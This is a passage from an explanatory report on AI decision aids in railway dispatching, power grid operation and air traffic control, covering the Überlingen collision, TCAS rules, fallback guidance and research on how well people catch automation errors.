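The optimiser also calculates how much better any other plan could be. If its best plan has 100 minutes of delay and it has proved that no plan can have less than 90, the gap is 10%. ADA-PMB doesn't use a plan if the gap is larger than 10%.

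Machine learning has only a small part in this. It predicts speed profiles for some trains and passes them to the optimiser as hints about where to look first. The optimiser can ignore the hints, so a bad one wastes time but can't produce a plan that breaks the rules. Zieger and Richta rejected machine learning as the main method because it is hard to explain why it produced a particular solution. DB InfraGO has to treat competing train companies equally, and a proven limit on how far a plan is from the best possible one helps it show that it does.

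People make the decision in two steps. The dispatcher reads the recommendation in a separate window, finds the trains on her main display and decides whether the recommendation is sensible. If it is, she phones the signaller, who checks that it is safe and sets the route. Recommendations usually cover about the next 20 minutes, and each shows how much time is left to act on it. If nobody acts, the trains continue in their existing order and the interlocking still keeps them apart.

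The phone call is a weak point. Zieger and Richta report that staff fail to carry out recommendations especially when there are many conflicts, which is when good advice would help most. DB InfraGO plans to build ADA-PMB into the dispatchers' workstations by the end of 2027, according to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*. A dispatcher could then accept a recommendation with a click, and the signaller would accept or reject it on screen, so the two would need to talk only if they disagreed.

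Some signallers already receive the advice directly rather than through a dispatcher. This began in 2025 on parts of the line from Munich to Lindau that no dispatcher monitors, according to slides by Richta (2025), who heads the team behind ADA-PMB. The interlocking makes this arrangement reasonably safe. But a signaller usually looks after a small area, so she may be less likely than a dispatcher to notice that a recommendation moves the delay somewhere else.

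### What happened when dispatchers followed the advice

Richta also gives results for 10,231 recommendations about the order in which trains should merge around Frankfurt. Trains ran as recommended in 7,183 cases, or about 70%. When they did, they gained an average of 100 seconds against the timetable. The effect varied a lot from place to place and was weak at Frankfurt's main station.

The 100 seconds is an estimate from ordinary operations, where dispatchers chose which advice to follow. They may have followed it mostly when the situation was easy, which would make the tool look better than it is. The 70% may also include cases where dispatchers would have chosen the same order anyway. A fairer test would show dispatchers the recommendations in randomly chosen hours and compare all the trains, including those that gave way.

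The other 30% suggests that dispatchers don't just accept whatever the software recommends, though some of those recommendations probably failed because nobody had time to make the phone call. As with SMART, the share of refusals doesn't show whether people refuse the right recommendations.

Other railways and parts of Deutsche Bahn use similar tools. According to ČeskéNoviny.cz's *Německé dráhy chtějí díky umělé inteligenci zmírnit zpoždění vlaků*, Deutsche Bahn claimed that AI had prevented 58,000 minutes of delay on three suburban networks in 2022. That is about 160 minutes a day across all trains on those networks. In Britain, the operator Avanti West Coast has begun a one-year trial of software that recommends a new timetable after staff enter a line closure or speed restriction. The software stores each solution for reuse in similar situations, according to Global Railway Review's *Rail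 Timetable optimisation for Better Service*. Staff will therefore have to check that an old plan fits the new disruption.

### Trains without drivers

Driverless trains go further than dispatching tools, because nobody approves each movement. Railway engineers describe them with five *grades of automation*.

| Grade | Who drives | What staff on the train do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A driver, by sight | Everything |
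| 1 | A driver, with automatic protection against speeding and passing red signals | Drive, stop and work the doors |
| 2 | The system, between stations | A driver in the cab watches the track, usually works the doors and takes over if necessary |
| 3 | The system | An attendant works the doors and handles emergencies |
| 4 | The system | Nothing, as no staff need to be on board |

Several metro lines in Paris and Copenhagen run at grade 4. Their control systems mostly follow fixed rules and don't need AI to recognise obstacles, because tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people off the track. A main-line train has to cope with level crossings and fallen trees, so it would need cameras and other sensors, and software to interpret their data. Bloomberg reports that Siemens Mobility has trains that can leave a depot by themselves and brake for obstacles on the way to their first station.

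Staff in a driverless metro's control room watch the trains' positions, the power supply and the cameras, respond to alarms, and talk to passengers over the intercom. They don't drive the trains remotely in normal service. If a bag jams a door, for example, the train stays at the platform and raises an alarm. An operator checks the camera, speaks to the passengers and tries to reopen the door. If that fails, she sends a member of staff who can fix the door or drive the train by hand. Meanwhile, she holds the trains behind the stopped one at stations so they don't get stuck in the tunnel.

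One operator can supervise many trains in this way because a train can usually wait while she works out what to do. But stopping immediately isn't always best. If there is smoke on board, the train should normally continue to the next station, where passengers can get out. If passengers have already forced the doors open in a tunnel, the operator needs to stop nearby trains and switch off the power to the track before anyone steps on it. The emergency stop is automatic, but a person who understands the situation may need to choose where the train stops.

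### Surviving the loss of any single element

Power grid operators have to match supply to demand continuously, keep the voltage within limits, and prevent lines from carrying so much current that they heat up and sag towards trees or the ground. They can disconnect lines, change how equipment is connected inside substations, or order power stations to produce more or less.

Under the *N-1* rule, a power grid must stay within its limits even after losing any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose three identical lines carry 900 megawatts into a city, 300 each, and each can safely carry 400. No line is overloaded, but if one failed, the other two would have to carry 450 each. The operator therefore has to reduce the total flow to 800 megawatts while all three lines are still working.

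She could have a power station near the city produce 100 megawatts more and a distant one produce 100 less, but that costs money. She might instead change the connections in a substation so that 100 megawatts take a longer route around the city. If one of the three lines then fails, the other two carry 400 each, or less if some power shifts to the longer route. If the longer route fails, its 100 megawatts return to the three lines, which can carry them.

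After a failure, the operator has to make the grid N-1 secure again, because it may not survive the next one. In September 2003, a Swiss line that carried power towards Italy shut down after electricity arced from it to a tree. This overloaded a second line, which could carry the extra power for only about 15 minutes. The Swiss and Italian control rooms agreed by phone to cut Italy's imports, but the cut was too small. The second line failed 24 minutes after the first, the remaining lines into Italy failed within seconds, and almost the whole country lost power.

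### How AI recommends switching

Changing connections is cheap and fast, but the number of options is enormous. Suppose a substation has two *busbars*, the metal bars that link its equipment, and six lines that can each connect to either one. There are 32 possible arrangements, counting mirror images as the same. Ten such substations have about a quadrillion arrangements between them. Even if the operator makes only three changes in a row, each at one of the ten substations, she has about 30 million sequences to consider. Simulating them all at one second each would take almost a year.

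An AI can learn from simulations which few changes are likely to help, and conventional software can then calculate their effects. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, describes the existing physics-based tools as robust but potentially too slow to search for new connections in real time. They are much better suited to checking a short list. The operator can use them to simulate each recommended change, then the loss of each element in turn, and reject any change that breaks the N-1 rule.

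This gives her a better check on an AI's plan than an air traffic controller would have with only the AI's own predictions to judge it by. The physics of a grid is well known, and the calculation doesn't depend on what the AI has learned. It can still be wrong if the data show an open switch as closed, since the AI and the simulator would both use the same data. The check would also be less independent if a control room replaced the conventional calculation with a neural network to save time. Bessa's project is developing such a network and training it to respect physical laws.

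Operators also need help managing the amount of information they receive. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) argued that systems built around ever more alarms were mentally overloading operators, but that full autonomy was unsuitable for such a large and critical system as the grid. It proposed an assistant that would organise information around decisions. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, many advisory tools of this kind would not count as high-risk.

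### From a competition to AI4REALNET

Much of the research on AI for grids grew out of a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, or L2RPN, which the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019. Contestants wrote programs that controlled a simulated grid in five-minute steps. A program could switch lines, rearrange substations and change the output of power stations, and its run ended early if the grid collapsed. In 2020, the organisers ran one contest with an opponent that disconnected lines and another with a growing share of renewable energy.

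The best programs kept the grid running in many situations where doing nothing led to a blackout. Several of them waited until a line came close to its limit, then simulated a short list of actions before choosing one. These results show that learned programs can find useful switching actions, but they provide little evidence about supervision, because nobody in a control room had to approve the actions.

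The 2021 competition came closer to addressing that problem by asking each program to raise an alarm before it failed and to indicate which part of the grid was in trouble. Alarms were limited, so programs couldn't earn a good score by raising them constantly.

AI4REALNET continues this work for power grids, railways and air traffic. The European project has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027. INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, coordinates it, and its partners include RTE and TenneT, which operates grids in the Netherlands and Germany. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report for the year to September 2025, distinguishes three arrangements: people keep full control, people and AI learn from each other, or a trustworthy AI takes full control.

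The project tests its methods in an open simulator for each field. For grids, its interface shows the operator the state of the network, warns her of risks and suggests actions she can adopt. A separate program is meant to predict when the AI is about to fail, so that she can take over earlier. This is useful if the AI has difficulty with a heavily loaded grid, but it probably won't help if the problem is missing from the data, for example when only the fire brigade knows about a fire under a power line.

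In its railway work, the project uses machine learning to improve a conventional planner. A slow method first finds the best set of paths for the trains. The AI then adjusts the weights that a faster method gives to different parts of the track, until the faster method produces similar paths. As with ADA-PMB's hints, machine learning guides the search while conventional software makes the plan. For air traffic, the researchers developed an interactive method for redrawing sector boundaries, which lets people express preferences as the program improves its proposals.

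The reported findings are mostly technical. For example, a program that learned to imitate good decisions did better than programs that learned by trial and error, although CORDIS doesn't give the margin. The project has also defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios that include simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures. Some indicators cover operators' workload, trust and experience of using the system.

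The most important gap in the grid project's CORDIS report is the lack of results from trials with operators. The ADA-PMB figures have weaknesses, but they come from real dispatchers working with real trains. Bessa said in February 2026 that the team planned to combine the components on a computer at RTE in April. If trials with operators follow, they should include some bad recommendations, because an operator who trusts the assistant and enjoys using it may still accept a switching action that leaves a town dependent on one line.

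### Guidance on fallback and oversight

Control systems for railways, grids and traffic lights are *operational technology*, meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart published guidance on using AI in such systems, together with agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary but unusually specific about how people should stay in charge.

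CISA separates passive AI systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which influence control directly. Operators can put a passive system's recommendations through the same approval process as any other change. CISA urges caution with active systems because a problem can grow before anyone notices it, and recommends limiting how much AI actively controls without a person in the loop. If an AI changes the control logic, engineers should add points where a person can intervene, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a separate sensor disagrees. CISA also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology.

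The advice on fallback is that an AI-enabled process needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual work. The organisation should decide in advance how poor the AI's output has to be before it switches back, and its emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Staff also have to keep the skills to work without it. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills, and suggests training people to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or what they can see and hear.

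A less obvious recommendation is to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose a grid is heading for trouble in one of every 1,000 five-minute periods, and an AI detects 95% of these cases but raises a false alarm in 2% of the other periods. The operator would get almost six false alarms a day and a correct one about every four days, so about 95% of the alarms would be false. An AI that warned of its own failures could easily have this problem, and its operators would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

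CISA's advice fits railway dispatching well, because dispatchers can return to the telephone and their own judgment while the interlocking keeps working. It's harder to follow on a grid whose operators depend on AI for complicated switching. If the AI fails, they are left with an arrangement of lines and substations that they might never have chosen themselves. They would need a simpler arrangement that they already know is safe, and a tested way to return to it.

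### Stopping a train and stopping a grid

A railway can usually respond to a serious fault by stopping the trains. This causes delays and can strand passengers in uncomfortable conditions, but it gives staff time to investigate. A driverless metro therefore needs people mainly to handle exceptions, and a dispatcher can safely ignore an AI whose output no longer makes sense.

A power grid has no equivalent of stopping the trains. Cutting off electricity stops lifts and traffic signals, forces hospitals to rely on emergency generators, and endangers people who use medical equipment at home. Restoring a collapsed grid can take many hours. Cutting off some customers can still be the best choice, because it can keep the power on for the rest. In continental Europe, automatic devices begin to do this when the grid's frequency falls from its normal 50 hertz to about 49.

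Grid supervision therefore has to happen mostly before a failure, because automatic protection acts within fractions of a second, much too quickly for a person to approve anything. The operator keeps the grid in a state that can survive the next failure, and restores that state within minutes after each one. An AI can suggest how to do this, but switching off the AI doesn't remove an overload, so the operator's job is closer to an air traffic controller's than to a train dispatcher's.

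## When should a machine be allowed to overrule a person?

Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute. At the 5-mile minimum separation, they are 20 seconds from meeting. A controller can easily need longer than that to redirect them by radio. In the Zurich control room in 2002, the radar picture updated every 12 seconds, and one urgent instruction took almost 8 seconds to say. If pilots then take 5 seconds to react, up to 25 seconds pass before either aircraft starts to change its path, not counting the time the controller needs to notice the conflict and decide what to do.

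An aircraft also needs time to move out of another's path. An airliner climbing at 1,500 feet a minute gains only 25 feet a second. This is why the last protection against a mid-air collision is an automatic system whose orders take priority over the controller's.

### How two aircraft agree on who climbs

Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) describes how it works:

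1. TCAS queries the *transponders* of nearby aircraft, which are radio devices that reply with each aircraft's altitude. It uses the replies to estimate how many seconds remain until the closest approach.
2. In cruising flight, a warning ("traffic, traffic") sounds about 48 seconds ahead. Pilots look for the other aircraft but must not manoeuvre yet.
3. At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft would still pass too close, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb". Despite the name, it is an order.
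4. TCAS also sends the other aircraft a message that rules out one direction, for example "do not pass above". The TCAS on that aircraft then has to choose the opposite direction. If both systems choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher identification code switches.
5. The pilots disconnect the autopilot and start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds. TCAS keeps recalculating, and can strengthen or reverse the order.

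If both crews respond after 5 seconds, each aircraft moves roughly 700 feet before the closest approach, so they pass about 1,400 feet apart. If only one responds and the other stays level, the gap is about 700 feet. If one crew obeys and the other moves in the same direction, there may be no gap.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

That happened near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs it almost second by second. A Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet in airspace that Zurich controlled, and their paths crossed at about a right angle.

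One controller was on duty there. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The remaining controller rolled his chair between two workstations because a delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen on a different radio frequency.

Technicians were also changing the control room's software that night. The radar was in a backup mode without the visual warning that normally marks a conflict two minutes ahead. The main telephone lines were off and the backup line had a fault, so the controller spent a long time on seven failed attempts to call Friedrichshafen. Controllers in Karlsruhe got a conflict alarm 128 seconds before the collision and tried and failed eleven times to phone him.

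The table shows what happened next.

| Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | No instruction |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb", as the pilot begins to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the pilot obeys |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | Descending |
| 22 | Descending | TCAS: "increase descent" |
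| 13 | Descending | Crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | Descending |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. A conflict alarm sounded in the Zurich control room 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody there heard it. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

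The controller's instruction came too late to keep the normal separation but early enough to prevent a collision. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time it hit the Boeing, so it would have passed well below if the Boeing had stayed level. According to simulations that BFU cites, the TCAS orders would also have worked if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

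Pilots needed a rule for whether to follow TCAS or the controller when their orders conflicted. The best reason to follow TCAS is that it can give both crews compatible orders at almost the same moment, while a controller speaks to one crew at a time and may not know what TCAS has ordered.

### The rule before and after

The rules in 2002 were contradictory. ICAO (2002) quoted training guidance from 1997 under which a pilot with conflicting orders should follow TCAS, but ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, yet described obeying air traffic control, together with keeping a lookout, as the most important way to avoid collisions. The plane's pilots had never practised with TCAS in a simulator.

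There had been warnings before Überlingen. In January 2001, a controller in Japan told a Boeing 747 to descend while TCAS was ordering it to climb. The crew descended towards another airliner that was following its own TCAS order to descend. The pilots saw each other and swerved in time, but 100 of the 677 people on the two aircraft were injured. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which was almost ready when the Überlingen collision happened, described another case in which a controller's instruction contradicted a TCAS order.

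The current rule is much clearer. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, which is also the European rule, pilots must immediately follow an order from the aircraft's collision avoidance system (TCAS), even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS order, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path.

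ICAO's procedures already called for pilots to report TCAS orders to controllers before Überlingen, but this didn't help because the controller never heard the report. Some countries now show TCAS orders on controllers' screens automatically, but EUROCONTROL notes that ICAO has no procedures for using this information.

### Planning for people who disobey

TCAS also had a flaw. The version on both aircraft could reverse an order that wasn't working, but not if the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude, as these two did. Engineers had already developed a modification that, according to the BFU, would have reversed the Boeing's order. The two aircraft would then have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had obeyed.

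The same failure to reverse turned up eight more times in Europe over the next five years. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes the testing of a revised fix, proposed in 2004, with simulations designed to find the limits of the TCAS logic. The new version, 7.1, checks whether its own aircraft is following the order and allows for a crew that isn't. Europe required it on all larger civil aircraft only from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. Verifying such a system therefore has to include checking what happens when people don't do what the designers expected.

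ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces most of the hand-written rules with a large table of numbers. Engineers build a statistical model of how aircraft move, rate how bad each undesirable outcome would be, and have a computer work out the best action for each situation in advance. In flight, the system estimates the aircraft's positions and speeds about once a second, allowing for sensor error, and looks up the best action in the table. If the designers treat a collision as 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary order, an order is worth giving when it reduces the chance of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000.

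ACAS X doesn't learn during flight, so engineers can test the finished table on huge numbers of simulated encounters. Europe approved the version for airliners in March 2025, but a month later EUROCONTROL's guide said it was unclear when the first equipped aircraft would fly there.

### A train that brakes against its driver

Railways let a machine overrule the driver. With *automatic train protection*, a computer on the train receives the distance to the next red signal and continuously calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time. A train at 160 km/h that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1,400 metres. With 700 metres left, the limit is about 113 km/h. If the driver goes too fast, the computer applies the brakes, and the driver can't release them until it's safe. The driver can still brake earlier or harder than the computer requires.

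In October 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit an express almost head-on, killing 31 people. The commuter train had only an older warning device, which sounded the same horn for yellow and red signals and braked only if the driver didn't press a button to cancel the warning. Drivers cancel such warnings many times a day. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen found that automatic train protection would have prevented the collision. The train company had decided against fitting it after a study found the costs outweighed the benefits.

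### Five conditions

The conditions that TCAS and train protection share suggest when a machine can reasonably overrule a person. The table applies those conditions to a harder case, an AI that tells aircraft how to resolve a conflict two minutes before they would lose separation.

| Condition | TCAS | Train protection | AI two minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Chooses up or down, and how fast | Brakes | Chooses turns, heights and speeds |
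| Verified function | Extensive tests and decades of use, but one serious flaw | A fairly simple calculation | Would need its own evidence |
| Independence from normal control | Makes its own measurements, but needs working transponders | Acts without the driver, but relies on signalling data | Probably uses the controller's radar and flight plans |
| Known safe action | Moving apart vertically, if both crews comply | Stopping, in most places | Depends on the surrounding traffic |
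| Too little time for a person | Yes | Often | Only if the controller is busy or absent |

The conflict monitor that switches a faulty road junction to flashing lights also meets all five.

Lack of time is the weakest argument for letting the AI overrule a controller. Suppose an aircraft has to climb 1,000 feet to avoid a conflict two minutes away. The climb takes about 40 seconds at 1,500 feet a minute, and the radar delay, the spoken instruction and the pilot's reaction add another 25. That leaves the controller about 55 seconds to notice the conflict and choose a solution, which is enough if she's watching and has nothing more urgent to do.

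The safe action is also harder to identify. An airliner at 480 knots flies 16 nautical miles in two minutes, so a turn that solves one conflict could easily create another. And if the AI uses the same data as the controller, it could make the same mistakes.

An AI with permission to instruct the Tupolev might have saved everyone at Überlingen. Karlsruhe's computers detected the conflict in time, but the only controller who could act on it was busy elsewhere. The AI wouldn't have overruled anyone, because nobody had made a decision.

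This suggests a compromise, the veto arrangement from the first section. The AI could show the controller its solution and send it automatically if she doesn't respond within, say, 30 seconds. If she rejects the solution or gives a different instruction, her decision should stand, and TCAS remains as a backup if she's wrong. But the AI should get even this much authority only after tests show that its instructions are reliably safe when nobody checks them, since that is when it would use the authority.

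The AI would also have to give way to TCAS. If it told a crew to descend while TCAS ordered a climb, it would repeat what the controller did at Überlingen. It would need to receive every TCAS order automatically, because a voice report could come too late, and immediately stop instructing the aircraft involved.

### Do these precedents justify wider autonomy?

People already trust machines in the last seconds before a possible collision, but those seconds are easier for a machine than the calmer minutes before in one important way, because so few options are left. TCAS doesn't have to account for storms, fuel or the next sector, and it doesn't try to restore normal separation. Trusting machines in those seconds may therefore not justify trusting them earlier.

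TCAS has no information about whether a climbing aircraft is about to level off safely below another one, and most of its orders come within 2,000 feet of the height where an aircraft is due to level off. Pilots and controllers often consider these orders unnecessary, but the disruption is usually short. An AI that controlled a whole sector with so little information would disrupt traffic all day, so the success of TCAS is weak evidence that an AI could run a sector.

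Still, the five conditions do not permanently limit machine priority to the last 35 seconds. An AI that worked only in fixed lanes, chose from a short list of moves and used its own surveillance data could meet most of the conditions. Giving it priority over a person would require evidence about its own task.

A serious objection to never letting a person overrule the machine is that the person then can't protect against faulty sensors. TCAS gets another aircraft's altitude from its transponder. If the reported altitude is 1,000 feet too low, TCAS could order a climb straight into the other aircraft, and the cockpit display would show the same wrong altitude.

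Letting pilots override TCAS whenever they disagree probably wouldn't help. EUROCONTROL warns that pilots who rely on their eyes may be looking at the wrong aircraft and can't predict how the other crew will respond to its own TCAS order. The Tupolev's crew knew that the Boeing was on their left, but the controller told them there was traffic on their right, and thirty seconds is little time to work out which source to believe.

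It's better to deal with faulty sensors before an emergency. TCAS shuts down if it loses the data from its own altimeter or transponder, and crews can set it to give warnings but not orders when an abnormal procedure requires it. But people can only plan around a failure they know about. In 2006, a business jet's transponder stopped working over Brazil without its crew noticing, which made the jet invisible to the TCAS on an approaching Boeing 737. The two collided, and all 154 people on the Boeing died. ACAS X can alert pilots if the transponder unexpectedly goes into standby.

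An off switch isn't always enough. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of wrong data from a single sensor. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual, so the first crew had little chance of understanding what was happening. The second crew switched off the electric system the software used, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't correct the controls by hand.

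## How well do people catch the errors of automation?

The value of a human check depends on the share of errors the person catches in time. The earlier illustrations used 70%, which was a guess. Measured rates range from about 20% to over 80%, depending on the task and who does the checking, and few of them come from working control rooms.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the classic reasons to expect people to catch few of automation's errors. It is mostly about process plants, such as chemical works, where designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators. That usually meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

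Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and a plant that has just failed is harder to control than usual. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of what is going on. Operators who run a plant by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone who suddenly takes over from a machine has to act on whatever she can see at that moment. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills.

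Monitoring is no easier, because designers install computers to decide faster and consider more factors than a person can. Nobody can check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. An automatic system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large to correct. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

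One of her claims goes further than its evidence. She wrote that if almost nothing happens on a display, even highly motivated people can watch it effectively for only about half an hour. The claim comes from experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and over 25% after that, a serious decline, but they still caught most of them. Controllers who direct traffic themselves also have a reason to keep looking at each aircraft. If an AI takes over the directing, they lose that reason, and their job becomes more like Mackworth's task.

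### One error in 50 shifts

Suppose an AI gives a controller 200 advisories a shift, and one in 10,000 is dangerously wrong. She will see a wrong one about once every 50 shifts, or four times in a working year of 200 shifts. The errors come at random, so there is a 37% chance that she sees none in any 50 shifts.

She will also reject some good advisories. If she rejects one good advisory in 1,000 and catches 70% of the bad ones, then over 50 shifts she rejects about ten good advisories and, on average, 0.7 bad ones. About 14 in 15 of her rejections are therefore mistakes. If she learns from experience, or if her manager keeps statistics on overrides, she will probably conclude that she should reject fewer of them.

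The same tool looks much worse to the organisation as a whole, even though each controller could honestly report that it is nearly perfect. If 1,000 controllers work such a shift every day, they receive a total of 20 dangerous advisories a day, and six get past the check.

People also seem to be worse at spotting errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched simulated baggage images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A later study found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners. If an AI made only one error in 10,000 cases, an experiment at that rate would need 10,000 trials to show each participant a single error. Detection rates measured in laboratories, where errors are more common, are therefore probably higher than people would achieve with a very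 reliable AI.

But many of those misses may have been hasty key presses. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let participants correct their previous answer, most of the effect disappeared. Controllers might also catch more errors if they could take back an acceptance before the instruction reached the pilot.

### When a conflict aid is wrong

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The simulation used the Free Flight concept, in which controllers and pilots share decisions. In the first experiment, the tool was reliable, and controllers performed better with it and found the work less demanding. In the second, the tool was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

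An aid like this can still be worth having. Suppose controllers catch 90% of conflicts unaided, but with the aid they catch 99% of the conflicts it marks and only 50% of those it misses. They catch more conflicts overall with the aid than without it as long as it misses fewer than about 18% of them. These rates are invented, and the calculation treats every conflict as equally dangerous. If the aid tends to miss the unusual conflicts that are hardest to resolve, the result could easily be worse.

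Researchers use two terms for relying too much on machines. *Complacency* means checking a machine less than its reliability warrants. *Automation bias* means letting the machine's output replace one's own judgment. This bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

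According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), people become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation monitored the engines. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants caught only about a third of its failures, though they did well when monitoring was their only task.

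This matters for traffic control, where controllers are usually given an AI because they have too much to do. A supervisor with spare attention may check the AI well at first, but then has to stay alert when nothing happens, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

The same review found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither simple practice nor instructions prevented them. This is a problem for the EU's AI Act, which calls for overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. A controller who is aware of the bias may still not have time to check the 50th suggestion properly.

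People can also reject good advice. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) studied why controllers reject automated advice. In one set of simulations, the advice presented as the machine's was sometimes a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution. Controllers accepted these replays more often than solutions in a colleague's style, but still rejected some. An overseer's rejections are therefore partly a matter of taste or mood, and a high rejection rate doesn't prove that she is catching errors.

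### Harder takeovers with more automation

The more of a task a machine does, the less the person has to do until the machine fails. Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested how much this matters in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They used rank correlations, where +1 means performance always rose with the degree of automation and −1 means it always fell.

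While the automation worked, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51. When it failed completely and people had to do the task by hand, the correlation was −0.34. So more automation tended to help in normal operation and hurt after a failure. The harm seemed to be concentrated at the step from automation that analyses information to automation that also chooses what to do. In the six experiments that included this step, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90.

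The last figure is weaker than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. The meta-analysis also scored Metzger and Parasuraman's work as showing no relation, which is a reason for some caution about their result too.

A breakdown is also easier to notice than a bad recommendation. The −0.34 is about handovers, where the person knows the machine has stopped. It doesn't measure how often people notice a wrong heading from a machine that seems to be working normally.

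Jamieson and Skraaning object on more basic grounds, doubting that anyone can use experimental data to predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system. Such systems, they argue, behave unpredictably and differ in kind from simple ones. Their own research with nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator did not reproduce the trade-off. Professional crews have colleagues, procedures and years of experience with the same plant, which students in a one-hour experiment lack.

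Still, the argument for keeping controllers involved in choosing actions has support beyond these correlations. A controller has to look at the surrounding aircraft to work out her own solution, but she can skip that step if she only reads the machine's solution, and she probably will when she is busy.

### Does a person plus an AI beat the AI alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a controller does with an advisory tool.

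The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. That shortfall was 0.27 for tasks with a fixed set of options, which are the closest to accepting or rejecting a heading.

Most of the difference depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The table shows an example of each from one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, with the same interface and AI accuracy.

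| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

These figures give a rough idea of how many errors people caught. With birds, the AI alone is wrong in 27 of every 100 cases, while people and the AI together are wrong in only 10. People must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63%. With hotel reviews, people changed at least four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

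This is a problem for the usual plan, which is to introduce an AI because it does the job better than people and then have people check it. Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983. A traffic authority that wants the bird result needs overseers who are better than the AI at something, even if they aren't better overall.

The meta-analysis is limited evidence about safety. Many of the participants were crowdworkers or students, and the experiments mostly measured average accuracy, with no extra penalty for a disaster. A controller who made traffic slightly less efficient but prevented one collision would score poorly on this measure. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how people would perform in any particular control room.

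Neither of two popular remedies, explaining the AI's output and showing how confident it was, significantly affected how well the human-AI combinations performed. This supports the doubts about using a language model's written reasoning to supervise traffic signals. Better explanations might still help, but a supplier who claims that explanations make its tool safe should have to provide evidence.

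### Newer evidence from trained staff

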